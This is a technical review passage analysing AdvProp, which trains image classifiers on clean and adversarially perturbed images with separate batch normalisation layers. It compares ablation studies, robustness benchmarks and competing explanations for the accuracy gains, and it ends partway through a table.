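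$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi_c,\,\phi_a}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,\phi_c,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\phi_a,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

The attack uses the auxiliary layers because the training loss on attacked images is computed with those layers. The main layers' statistics and the gradients for their affine parameters $\phi_c$ come only from clean images, so attacked images can influence the final network only through the shared weights $\theta$.

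The second set of batch normalisation layers adds about 0.5% to the parameters of B7 during training and nothing afterwards. Most of the extra computation comes from the attacks. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) puts the total at seven times that of ordinary training. It also mentions that its version, which needs less computation, had to switch from a targeted to an untargeted attack. The original attacks therefore seem to have pushed images towards a chosen wrong class, although the formula describes an attack that raises the loss for the true label.

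### Clean accuracy and the strength of the attack

Xie and colleagues trained each EfficientNet with budgets from 1 to 4 out of 255. They used one attack step for a budget of 1 and, for larger budgets, one step more than the budget. All the networks in the table, including those with ordinary training, were trained with AutoAugment, a fixed set of random rotations, colour changes and similar alterations to the training images.

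| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, ε = 1 | AdvProp, ε = 4 | Gain with the best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% | +0.3 |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 79.2% | +0.4 |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.3% | +0.2 |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% | +0.2 |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.3% | +0.3 |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | +0.6 |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.8% | +0.6 |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.7 |

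They also built a still larger network, B8, and AdvProp raised its accuracy from 84.8% to 85.5%, the best result until then without extra training data. With AdvProp, B8 also beat a network with over nine times as many parameters that had been pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

The gain is much clearer for the large networks than for the small ones. A gain of 0.7 points is about 350 more correct answers on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, several times the usual variation between runs. The gains of 0.2 points for B2 and B3 are much closer to that variation. They also come from choosing the best of four budgets on the same photographs used to report the result, which slightly favours AdvProp. With a budget of 4, B0 did worse than with ordinary training, and B1 and B2 gained nothing.

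Smaller networks did best with weak attacks and larger ones with strong attacks, although B7's accuracy varied by only 0.2 points across the attack strengths tested. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong attacks, even with separate batch normalisation layers. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

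The details of the attack had little effect on accuracy. PGD without its random starting point gave B7 85.2%, and without the projection that enforces the budget it gave 85.3%. B5 reached 84.3% with all three versions. Xie and colleagues did not try random noise of the same size with its own normalisation layers, so these comparisons do not show that the perturbation has to be an attack. They cite earlier failed attempts to improve clean accuracy with random noise, but those networks had only one set of normalisation layers.

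AdvProp also worked on ResNets, an older and widely used family of networks. Mei and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper, later repeated the experiment on ResNet-50. Ordinary training gave 76.2% accuracy on clean images, and AdvProp gave 77.0% with a five-step attack and 77.5% with a one-step attack. As with the small EfficientNets, the weaker one-step attack gave higher clean accuracy, but it gave lower accuracy on corrupted images.

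### Outside checks on the released networks

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks, including the EfficientNets that Google had released. This is an independent check of the measurements, but not of the training. The last two columns give average accuracy over many kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog.

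| Network | Clean, AutoAugment | Clean, with AdvProp | Corrupted, AutoAugment | Corrupted, with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 81.05% | 81.09% | 55.50% | 60.60% |
| B4 | 82.55% | 82.69% | 59.59% | 64.88% |
| B5 | 83.63% | 84.30% | 62.30% | 67.76% |
| B6 | 84.13% | 84.76% | 63.42% | 68.65% |
| B7 | 84.33% | 85.09% | 62.77% | 68.92% |

The gains on clean images remain for B5 to B7 but nearly disappear for B3 and B4. The gains on corrupted images are about five or six points at every model size.

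Researchers use the ImageNet validation set both to tune their methods and to report results, which Touvron and colleagues call illegitimate because it can hide overfitting to those particular photographs. One way to check for this is to test networks on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to match the original. Taori and colleagues measured how much better each network does on ImageNetV2 than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. Adding AdvProp to AutoAugment raised this figure from 0.32 to 0.66 points for B7, and AdvProp also raised it for the other four networks in the table. The gain on clean images is therefore unlikely to come from tuning on the validation set.

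Touvron and colleagues found that the record-setting B8 and the smaller B7, both trained with AdvProp, scored the same 76.1% on ImageNetV2, although B8 was 0.3 points ahead on the original photographs. This casts doubt on the value of the larger network but not on AdvProp.

### How much the second set of layers adds

The gain from AdvProp over ordinary training combines the effects of the attacked images and of the second set of layers. To separate them, Xie and colleagues also ran mixed adversarial training with a single set, at a budget of 4. On ResNets the second set made all the difference:

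| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Mixed, one set of layers | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| Mixed, two sets (AdvProp) | 77.1% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

Training on attacked images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points with one set of batch normalisation layers, but raised it by 0.4 points with two. Across the four networks, accuracy was 2.2 to 3.6 points higher with two sets than with one, a difference far larger than the variation between runs.

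On EfficientNets, the benefit of a second batch normalisation set shrank as the models grew. AdvProp beat training with a single set by 0.9 points on B0, about 0.5 on most of the middle sizes, 0.3 on B6 and 0.1 on B7. Training with a single set had already raised B7's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.1%, so 0.6 of AdvProp's 0.7-point gain there did not depend on the second set. This weakens the paper's case for the second set, which is its central idea. It also contradicts the common view, repeated in the paper, that directly mixing clean and attacked images lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

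Xie and colleagues attribute the result to large networks' ability to learn a common representation of clean and attacked images, which leaves less mismatch for the auxiliary batch normalisation layers to correct. To test this, they sent clean images through the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones in networks trained with AdvProp. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 but by only 1.9 for B7, and the drop shrank steadily in between. The comparison fits their explanation, but it changes the affine parameters as well as the normalisation statistics, so it does not isolate a mismatch in the statistics. For B3, clean images scored 78.6% through the auxiliary layers, close to the 78.2% of a B3 trained only on attacked images. The auxiliary path seems to act much like a conventional adversarially trained network that shares most of its weights with a more accurate one.

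Size cannot be the whole explanation, because even ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points with a single set. Xie and colleagues suggest that the architecture matters too, but leave the question open. The training recipe could also account for part of the difference, because the EfficientNets used AutoAugment while the ResNets followed their original settings.

They attribute the losses in all earlier ImageNet studies to weaker networks and stronger attacks, with budgets of 16 instead of 4. The second reason is hard to reconcile with their own ResNet results. Kurakin and colleagues reported a loss of only 0.8 points with budgets of up to 16, whereas the single-set ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points with a budget of 4. Kurakin and colleagues used one attack step instead of five and gave attacked images less than a third of the weight of clean ones, so the number of steps and the weighting may matter as much as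 the budget.

A stronger attack, with a budget of 6 and seven steps, slightly widened the gap between the two methods on B7. AdvProp rose to 85.3% and the single set fell to 85.0%. The mismatch hypothesis predicts this wider gap, but each result changed by only 0.1 points, which could be ordinary variation between training runs.

### Distorted and unusual images

The second set of layers made a larger difference on three harder test sets:

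- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The score is the mean corruption error, so lower is better.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered but difficult photographs. Its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
- Stylized-ImageNet repaints the photographs in other textures, so that a network has to rely more on shape.

The abstract and tables of Xie and colleagues' paper give B7's gains as 6.5 points on ImageNet-C and 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet, but the introduction gives 9.0 and 5.0. The figures below come from the tables.

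| Network and training | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B6, ordinary | 60.6 | 34.5% | 20.9% |
| B6, mixed, one set | 55.8 | 37.0% | 24.7% |
| B6, AdvProp | 53.6 | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| B7, ordinary | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| B7, mixed, one set | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| B7, AdvProp | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

On B7, the second set added only 0.1 points on clean images, but it accounted for 3.1 of the 6.5 points gained on ImageNet-C, 4.3 of the 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 1.5 of the 4.8 on Stylized-ImageNet. So the second set helps large networks, though mostly on images unlike those they trained on. The mismatch hypothesis does not obviously predict this, because if a single set harmed B7 by misnormalising clean images, it should also lower accuracy on clean images.

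AdvProp networks do about as well on ImageNet-A as ordinary networks of the same clean accuracy would, so their gain there is less impressive than it looks. Taori and colleagues point out that the way the dataset's makers chose the photographs produces a sharp bend in the results. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance, and above that level small improvements on ImageNet go with very large ones on ImageNet-A. From B5 to B7, ordinary EfficientNets gain 0.8 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on ImageNet-A, or about ten points for every one. AdvProp raised B7's clean accuracy by 0.7 points, which at that rate should bring about 7 points on ImageNet-A, matching the gain observed. The same estimate comes within about a point for B5 and B6. The B7 trained on clean and attacked images with a single set of batch normalisation layers falls about 3.5 points short of this trend.

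On ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, AdvProp helped more than a larger network did. With ordinary training, moving from B5 to B7 reduced the corruption error on ImageNet-C by 2.9 points and raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet by 1.0. Training B7 with AdvProp improved these results by 6.5 and 4.8 points, with a similar gain on clean images. Small networks also benefited. B0 improved by 4.5 points on ImageNet-C, and B3 by 5.1 points on ImageNet-C and 3.6 on Stylized-ImageNet, although neither gained more than 0.3 on clean images. Xie and colleagues take this to mean that training on attacked images makes a network rely more on overall shape and less on local texture.

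The networks also resisted weak attacks better, even though their main batch normalisation layers had processed only clean images in training. Taori and colleagues averaged accuracy over several PGD attacks, with L∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and two small L2 budgets. B5 scored 32.4% with AutoAugment alone and 50.2% with AdvProp.

### A third set of layers

If attacked images need their own batch normalisation layers because they come from a different distribution, other altered images might need them too. Xie and colleagues tested this with three sets of layers: the main set for clean images without AutoAugment, a second for images altered by AutoAugment and a third for attacked images. B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% with ordinary AdvProp to 77.9%. B1, B2 and B4 gained 0.2 points each, B3 and B5 gained 0.1, and B6 and B7 did not change.

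Small networks benefit most from the separation, as the mismatch hypothesis predicts. However, the main layers now also process training images that, like the test images, have not been through AutoAugment. This closer match could explain the gain even if the attacked images contributed nothing. The paper does not include a version with separate layers for AutoAugment but no attacks, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

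### Comparison with ordinary augmentation

Adding altered images with their correct labels is a form of data augmentation, so AdvProp has to compete with cheaper kinds. Xie and colleagues started from basic cropping and flipping and added AutoAugment, AdvProp with a budget of 4, or both:

| Added to basic augmentation | B0 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
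| AdvProp | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Both | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.2 |

AutoAugment was better up to B4, and AdvProp was better from B5 upwards. On B7, combining them gave most of the sum of their separate gains, so their benefits overlapped only partly. On B0, adding AdvProp at this strength to AutoAugment made the network slightly worse.

*RandAugment* (2019), a later alternative to AutoAugment, picks alterations at random and applies them at one adjustable strength. Without any attacked images, it raised B7's accuracy from 84.0% to 85.0%, compared with 84.4% for AutoAugment. AdvProp without AutoAugment reached 84.9%, so by these figures, tuning ordinary augmentation properly improved accuracy as much as adding attacked images.

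Taori and colleagues tested the released networks under identical conditions. On clean images, B7 scored 85.09% with AdvProp and AutoAugment and 84.73% with RandAugment. On corrupted images, RandAugment was slightly ahead, at 69.12% against 68.92%. On B5, however, AdvProp led by 0.8 points on clean images and by 4.4 on corrupted ones. AdvProp's advantage over good ordinary augmentation was therefore smaller and less consistent than the comparison with AutoAugment suggests. Xie and colleagues did not combine AdvProp with RandAugment, so their results do not show how much the attacks would add to it.

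### Does AdvProp reduce overfitting?

Xie and colleagues infer from better test results that AdvProp "effectively prevents overfitting". Direct evidence would be a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, but they report no training accuracy.

The effect of network size is the strongest support for that inference. Larger networks can memorise more of their training images, and they gained more from AdvProp. Larger EfficientNets also take larger images, so either network size or image size could explain their larger gains. ResNets are a cleaner comparison because they normally use the same image size at every depth. Their gain also rose with depth, from 0.4 points for ResNet-50 to 0.8 for the two deepest. The drop in B0's accuracy when trained with strong attacks fits too, since a network that is unlikely to overfit has little to gain from a regulariser.

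The finding that larger networks did best with stronger attacks is weaker support than it seems. *RandAugment* reports that larger networks also did best with stronger ordinary augmentation. But it also found that the best strength for a network trained on CIFAR-10 increased with the amount of training data. If the best strength depended only on how much a network overfits, it should have decreased, because a network overfits less when it has more data. *RandAugment*'s tentative explanation is that strong alterations drown out the signal in a small dataset.

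The gains across test sets also suggest that AdvProp does more than reduce overfitting. Less overfitting should mainly help on new images of the same kind as the training set. AdvProp improved the large networks by less than one point on such images, but by several points on corrupted and repainted ones. B3 gained almost nothing on clean images but improved considerably on the corrupted and repainted ones. A change in which features the network relies on, such as a shift from texture to shape, explains this more naturally than reduced overfitting does.

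Extra computation is another possible cause. Each weight update in AdvProp uses gradients from twice as many images as in ordinary training, and the attack requires further passes through the network. Single-set training failed on ResNets, so extra attacked images and computation are not enough by themselves. But Xie and colleagues do not report an ordinary network trained with the same amount of computation, so their results do not show how much it would gain.

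Training accuracies and experiments on fractions of ImageNet would help to show whether AdvProp works mainly by reducing overfitting. If it does, its gain should grow as the training set shrinks, as Tsipras and colleagues found for adversarial training on MNIST.

### ImageNet accuracy since AdvProp

In 2020, Touvron and colleagues raised B8's record of 85.5% to 85.7% by briefly retraining the network's last layers at a different image resolution, although this did not improve its score on ImageNetV2. Pretraining on more images produced much larger gains. *CoAtNet* (2021) reached 90.88% this way, and in May 2026 the highest score on the leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) was 91.0%. Mishra, Lin and colleagues at Meta report 89.3% in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) after pretraining on billions of images from Facebook and Instagram.

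Networks trained on ImageNet alone have improved much less. In *ViT-5*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) reached 86.0% with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They did not aim for the highest possible score, and other designs may do better. ViT-5's gains come from changes to the architecture, not from attacked images, though Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille worked on both AdvProp and ViT-5.

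At this level, errors in the labels limit what the score can show. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports new annotations of the validation images, with which the original labels agree only 90.02% of the time. A network that scores above 90% on the original labels must therefore be reproducing some of their mistakes or peculiarities. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* notes that the best models exceed 95% on newer sets of labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) finds that label quality and the details of the test procedure can account for conflicting conclusions about which kind of model classifies images better.

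## Ablation experiments: what the second batch normalisation does

AdvProp's second set of batch normalisation layers duplicates both the normalisation statistics and the affine parameters. According to the mismatch hypothesis, the benefit comes from the separate statistics. Later experiments duplicated one component at a time to test which one matters. Most of these experiments measured both clean and robust accuracy, and the same change can improve one while reducing the other.

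### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and attacked images come from two different domains. They wanted robust networks, and their main evidence concerns robustness. They trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a targeted 30-step PGD attack and an L∞ budget of 16 out of 255, then tested it with a 2,000-step version of the same attack. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images and one set of batch normalisation layers, robust accuracy was 20.9%. Training on attacked images alone raised it to 39.2%.

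They argued that the shared layers could not estimate useful statistics from the mixture. Two changes that avoid the mixing gave results consistent with this. With a second set of layers, the network still trained on clean images and reached 38.3% robust accuracy through the auxiliary layers. With group normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image, it reached 39.0%.

Clean accuracy varied much less. Ordinary training gave 78.9%, mixed training with one set of batch normalisation layers gave 78.0%, and the network with two sets gave 79.3% when using its main set. The large effect behind the hypothesis is therefore on robustness, while clean accuracy rose only 0.4 points above ordinary training.

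Mismatched statistics do not obviously explain all of the robustness results either. Against a ten-step attack, the network trained on both clean and attacked images was more accurate than the one trained on attacked images alone (56.2% versus 52.5%). It fell behind only against much longer attacks, so it seems to have learned to resist short attacks without becoming robust in general. Removing clean images from training also did not improve robustness steadily. Accuracy against the 2,000-step attack fell to 15.3% when 40% of the clean images were removed, then rose again as more were removed.

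### Doubling one component at a time

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack (PGD-10) and L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. They measured robust accuracy with PGD-10 and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks.

Zhang and colleagues first swapped the statistics during training, so that the network normalised attacked images with the mean and variance of clean ones, and vice versa. At a budget of 16/255, the swapped network still had 22.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 22.5% without the swap and 0.5% with a single set of layers. If wrong statistics caused the damage, the swap should have lowered accuracy sharply. These figures are for the path that processes attacked images. The paper does not report how the swap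 affected the path for clean images, so the experiment provides little evidence about AdvProp's gain in clean accuracy.

In their next experiment, they first used separate affine parameters for clean and adversarial images but computed the statistics from the mixed batch. They then computed separate statistics but shared the affine parameters. The last two columns give robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255.

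| What the network has two of | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Robust accuracy, clean path | Robust accuracy, attacked path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one set of layers) | 88.06% | 93.70% | 7.03% | same path |
| Statistics and affine parameters | 94.91% | 94.18% | 0.10% | 46.19% |
| Affine parameters only | 94.74% | 94.30% | 0.04% | 44.63% |
| Statistics only | 89.22% | 86.35% | 42.95% | 42.96% |

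The affine parameters account for nearly all of the benefit to clean accuracy. At the smaller budget, doubling them raised accuracy by 6.7 points, and doubling the statistics as well added another 0.2. Doubling the statistics alone raised accuracy by 1.2 points at the smaller budget but lowered it by 7.4 points at the larger one.

Much of this benefit comes from recovering accuracy that was lost in mixed training. Elsewhere in the paper, a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images reaches 94.0%. Compared with that baseline, mixed training with one set of layers lost 5.9 points at a budget of 8/255, while two full sets gained 0.9 points and two sets of affine parameters gained 0.7. At 16/255, the gains were 0.2 and 0.3 points respectively. The paper gives only one figure for each setting, so gains this small could easily be due to chance.

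Using two sets of batch normalisation statistics does improve robustness. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7% to 43%, although the gain was smaller at the larger budget. Which set the network used at test time made almost no difference. Separate statistics therefore seem to help by changing what the shared weights learn, rather than by giving each image the right mean and variance at test time.

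The first row of the table is also hard to explain with the mismatch hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a stronger attack should move attacked images further from clean ones and so reduce clean accuracy more, but clean accuracy with one set of layers was 5.6 points higher at 16/255 than at 8/255. The network trained at 16/255 had a robust accuracy of 29.9% under PGD-10 but only 0.5% under AutoAttack. It had probably learned to defeat the particular attack used in training, which reduced clean accuracy only slightly, instead of becoming robust, which usually reduces it a lot.

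Zhang and colleagues then replaced batch normalisation with layers that normalise each image separately. With layer normalisation, mixed training at 16/255 gave 75.1% clean accuracy with shared affine parameters and 88.4% through the clean path with separate ones. With group normalisation, the figures were 81.9% and 91.8%. These layers have no batch statistics, so contaminated batch statistics cannot have caused the lower accuracy with shared parameters. Sharing did not lower accuracy with instance normalisation, which treats each channel of each image separately and gave 92.6% with shared parameters and 92.4% with separate ones. A vision transformer also did slightly better with shared parameters. The paper gives no results for ordinary training with these layers, so the figures cannot show whether mixed training improves on it.

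Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) had earlier found the same pattern without adversarial examples. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, they sent lightly altered images through the main batch normalisation layers and heavily altered ones through the auxiliary layers. Their network reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one set of layers, 96.1% with separate statistics only, and 96.3% with separate statistics and separate scale and shift parameters. The difference is small, but these figures are averages of ten runs and measure clean accuracy directly.

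### The accurate path is not robust

The path with the higher clean accuracy gives almost no protection against attackers. In Zhang and colleagues' network with two full sets of layers, the clean path correctly classified 94.91% of unaltered images but only 0.32% of images attacked with PGD-10 at 8/255. The path for attacked images correctly classified 51.33% of attacked images but only 82.77% of unaltered ones. Users have to choose a path without knowing whether an image has been attacked, and AdvProp always uses the clean one.

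AdvProp networks resist attacks better than ordinary networks do, but the attacks tested were weak, with L∞ budgets of at most 2/255. A network that resists these can still fail completely against larger changes that people barely notice. Better clean accuracy is therefore no reason to use an AdvProp network where someone may try to deceive it.

### Do attacked images have different statistics?

To support their hypothesis, Xie and Yuille plotted the mean and variance stored in the two sets of layers for 20 channels of a ResNet-152. The values for clean and attacked images differed clearly. Zhang and colleagues object that the plots don't isolate the effect of the images, because the statistics at any layer also depend on the affine parameters of the layers before it.

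For example, suppose an activation has mean 0 and variance 1 after normalisation. The main layer has scale 1 and shift 0, and the auxiliary layer has scale 2 and shift 1. For the same images, the activation then leaves the main layer with mean 0 and variance 1, and the auxiliary layer with mean 1 and variance 4. If nothing between the layers changes these values, the next set of layers will record different statistics for the two paths.

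To separate the two influences, Zhang and colleagues passed both clean and attacked images through both paths and recorded the statistics again. The two kinds of image had nearly the same statistics on the same path, but the same images had quite different statistics on different paths. Most of the gap in the original plots therefore came from the affine parameters. This objection applies more strongly to a similar plot in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which compares a network trained on clean images with another trained on attacked ones, so all of the weights differ.

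*DAT* (2024) reports related measurements from a ResNet-18 with two sets of batch normalisation layers. The two sets had similar means and variances, but their affine parameters differed widely, especially in the early layers and the last one. These measurements do not compare clean with attacked images, because one set handles original images, the other handles images recombined in the frequency domain, and each also processes attacked versions of its own images.

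Zhang and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial attacks on a network trained only on clean images, altering the test images by up to 16/255 in each case. Noise reduced the network's accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, and the attack reduced it to zero. Yet both shifted the normalisation statistics by similar amounts, so the mean and variance of each channel hardly reflect what makes an attacked image so damaging.

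The statistics still have to match the affine parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attacked path's statistics with those stored in the main layers, its robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 fell from 51.3% to 17.1%. When they recomputed the statistics from clean images sent through the attacked path, robust accuracy was 51.8%. In this experiment, the statistics had to be computed on the path that used them, but it hardly mattered whether the images were clean or attacked.

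Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, also found that the statistics and affine parameters depend on each other. They took an ordinary ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and adapted only its batch normalisation to attacked images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Updating the statistics alone left robust accuracy below 1%. Training the affine parameters with the old statistics raised it to 14.7% but reduced clean accuracy to 22.9%. Changing both gave 29.5% robust accuracy and about 70% clean accuracy. All of these networks had lower clean accuracy than the original, so the experiment helps to explain how the layers produce robustness but not why AdvProp improves accuracy.

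Some papers still give the older explanation despite these results. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations* (2024) adds separate layers because of a "domain shift", and *DisCoPatch* (2025) repeats that the different distributions of clean and attacked samples make batch normalisation less effective.

### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training involves two tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks. The tasks need somewhat different functions, even if the images have similar statistics. Separate affine parameters help because they let the network treat the same features differently for each task. For instance, a scale close to zero can switch off a feature that is useful on clean images but easy to attack.

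If this is right, the separate parameters need not be in the normalisation layers. Zhang and colleagues kept one set of batch normalisation layers and gave the network two final linear classifiers, one for each task. At a budget of 16/255, the clean classifier had 91.4% clean accuracy and 1.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other had 60.7% and 16.5%. The network had again split into an accurate path and a fairly robust one, which supports the two-task account of the split. But the experiment did not reproduce the gain in clean accuracy, since the accurate path was 2.6 points below ordinary training.

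Another experiment took the opposite approach, with one set of layers and an extra loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%, as one would expect if the clean and adversarial tasks compete.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) gives more direct evidence of competition. It compares the gradients of the clean and attacked losses on artificial data, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and finds that they pull the weights in conflicting directions, with more conflict at larger attack budgets. This explains why separate parameters might prevent a drop in clean accuracy, but not why training on attacked images would raise clean accuracy above that of ordinary training. For that, the shared weights must learn something useful from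 the attacked images, or the additional task must act as a regulariser.

### Adapters in vision transformers

An adapter is a small group of parameters reserved for one task or kind of input in a network that otherwise shares its weights. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) treated AdvProp's second set of batch normalisation layers as an adapter and looked for the smallest adapter that would have the same effect.

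They first trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an untargeted attack and an L∞ budget of 4/255. With shared statistics and separate affine parameters, the network kept high clean accuracy and matched the robust accuracy of a network with two full sets of both, at over 34%. When the statistics and affine parameters were both shared, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the version with shared statistics always normalised attacked images with running averages instead of the statistics of the current batch. Still, the result agrees with the later CIFAR-10 experiments.

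Group normalisation with shared parameters also lost its robustness, contrary to what Xie and Yuille had found. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their own stronger, untargeted attack. The kind of attack could also explain some of the conflicting results on clean accuracy. With one set of normalisation layers, training on Xie and Yuille's targeted attack lowered ResNet-152's clean accuracy by only 0.9 points at a budget of 16, while training on an untargeted attack with half that budget lowered the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 16.8 points.

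Rebuffi and colleagues ran their main experiments on ViT-B16, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and no batch normalisation. Besides the patches of the image, it processes a classification token, an extra vector learned in training. They gave it two such tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked ones, which added 768 parameters. The final classifier does not take the token as input, so the token can affect the answer only by changing how the network processes the patches.

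| Training of ViT-B16 on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy on the same path |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% |
| Attacked images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Mixed, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Mixed, two classification tokens | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Mixed, two sets of normalisation scales and shifts | 83.63% | 0% |
| Mixed, two sets of position embeddings | 83.65% | 0.02% |

The two tokens raised clean accuracy by 0.92 points over ordinary training, or about 460 more correct answers on the validation set. Other adapters gave nearly the same result, so normalisation layers do not seem to be essential. A few separate parameters almost anywhere in the network were enough. Rebuffi and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why such a small change makes so much difference.

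Giving attacked images 60% of the weight in the loss instead of half raised clean accuracy further, to 83.76%. Using one-step attacks reduced it to about 81%, below ordinary training. The path for attacked images then had no robustness, and Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that the attacks had stopped fooling the network during training. If so, the gain depends on attacks that keep fooling the network. One-step attacks do not always fail this way, though. Mei and colleagues found that they gave a ResNet-50 better clean accuracy than five-step attacks did.

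The clean path did improve on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, from 64.5% to 69.9% in the version with more weight on attacked images. As with AdvProp, this gain was several times larger than the gain on unaltered photographs. Deliberate attacks still reduced the clean path's accuracy to nearly zero.

Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer from scratch on seven other datasets, with two classification tokens and budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Clean accuracy improved on all seven at the best budget, rising from 94.63% to 97.07% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.21% to 81.27% on CIFAR-100. An attack that was too strong could undo the benefit. On DMLAB, a set of images from simulated environments, accuracy rose from 55.66% to 58.94% at 1/255 but fell to 53.64% at 8/255.

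Most of these gains are larger than the one on ImageNet. This fits the idea that attacked images reduce overfitting, since vision transformers tend to do poorly on small datasets without pretraining. The evidence is indirect, however, because the network and the images changed along with the amount of data. Choosing the best of four budgets after seeing the results also inflates the gains a little. Longer training could account for part of the gain too, because these experiments don't include an ordinary network trained with the same total computation.

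### Removing batch normalisation

If batch normalisation causes the problem, another remedy is to remove it, as Wang and colleagues did in NoFrost (normaliser-free robust training). Their method uses a version of ResNet that keeps training stable by standardising the weights instead of the activations, so the images in a batch cannot affect one another. They trained on half clean and half attacked ImageNet photographs, using an untargeted ten-step attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

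| ResNet-50 | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Mixed training, clean accuracy | Mixed training, robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With batch normalisation | 76.06% | 59.28% | 13.57% |
| Without batch normalisation | 75.02% | 74.06% | 22.45% |

Mixed training lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point without batch normalisation, compared with 16.8 points with it. Training on attacked images still did not raise clean accuracy above that of ordinary training, with or without normalisation, so NoFrost only offers a better compromise between accuracy and robustness.

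The result shows that batch normalisation and mixed training can interact very badly, but it does not isolate mixed statistics as the cause, because removing the layers also removes their affine parameters and changes how the whole network trains. In a smaller ResNet-26, Wang and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with instance normalisation, which computes statistics separately for each image. Clean accuracy rose only from 52.65% to 56.78%, compared with 70.13% for NoFrost. Some of that shortfall probably comes from instance normalisation itself. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found that instance normalisation lowered the ImageNet accuracy of two ordinary ResNets by 7 to 9 points compared with batch normalisation.

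NoFrost's high clean accuracy also calls for caution. In the paper's appendix, the same method gave clean accuracy of only 69.87% at a budget of 2 and 66.05% at a budget of 4, although weaker attacks should reduce it less. The CIFAR-10 network with one set of layers also had higher clean accuracy at the larger budget, in that case because it had hardly become robust. NoFrost did keep 9.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8, compared with 6.2% with batch normalisation. But Rebuffi and colleagues say that removing the layers weakens resistance to stronger attacks.

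In the same study, two sets of batch normalisation layers failed to improve clean accuracy on ResNet-26, where the clean path reached 69.71%, 3 points less than ordinary training. The network was small and the attack was strong, the combination that also worked worst for AdvProp on EfficientNets. Using separate layers can evidently limit the damage from attacked images, but it doesn't guarantee a gain.

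### Random noise with its own layers

Perhaps the perturbation does not need to be an attack at all. Random noise had failed to improve accuracy with one set of layers, but Merchant and colleagues tested it with a second set, using a small network called WideResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-10. The main layers processed images altered by flipping, cropping and Cutout, which blanks out a square. The auxiliary layers processed one of four kinds of stronger alteration:

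| Images in the auxiliary layers | Clean accuracy, one set of layers | Clean accuracy, two sets |
|---|---|---|
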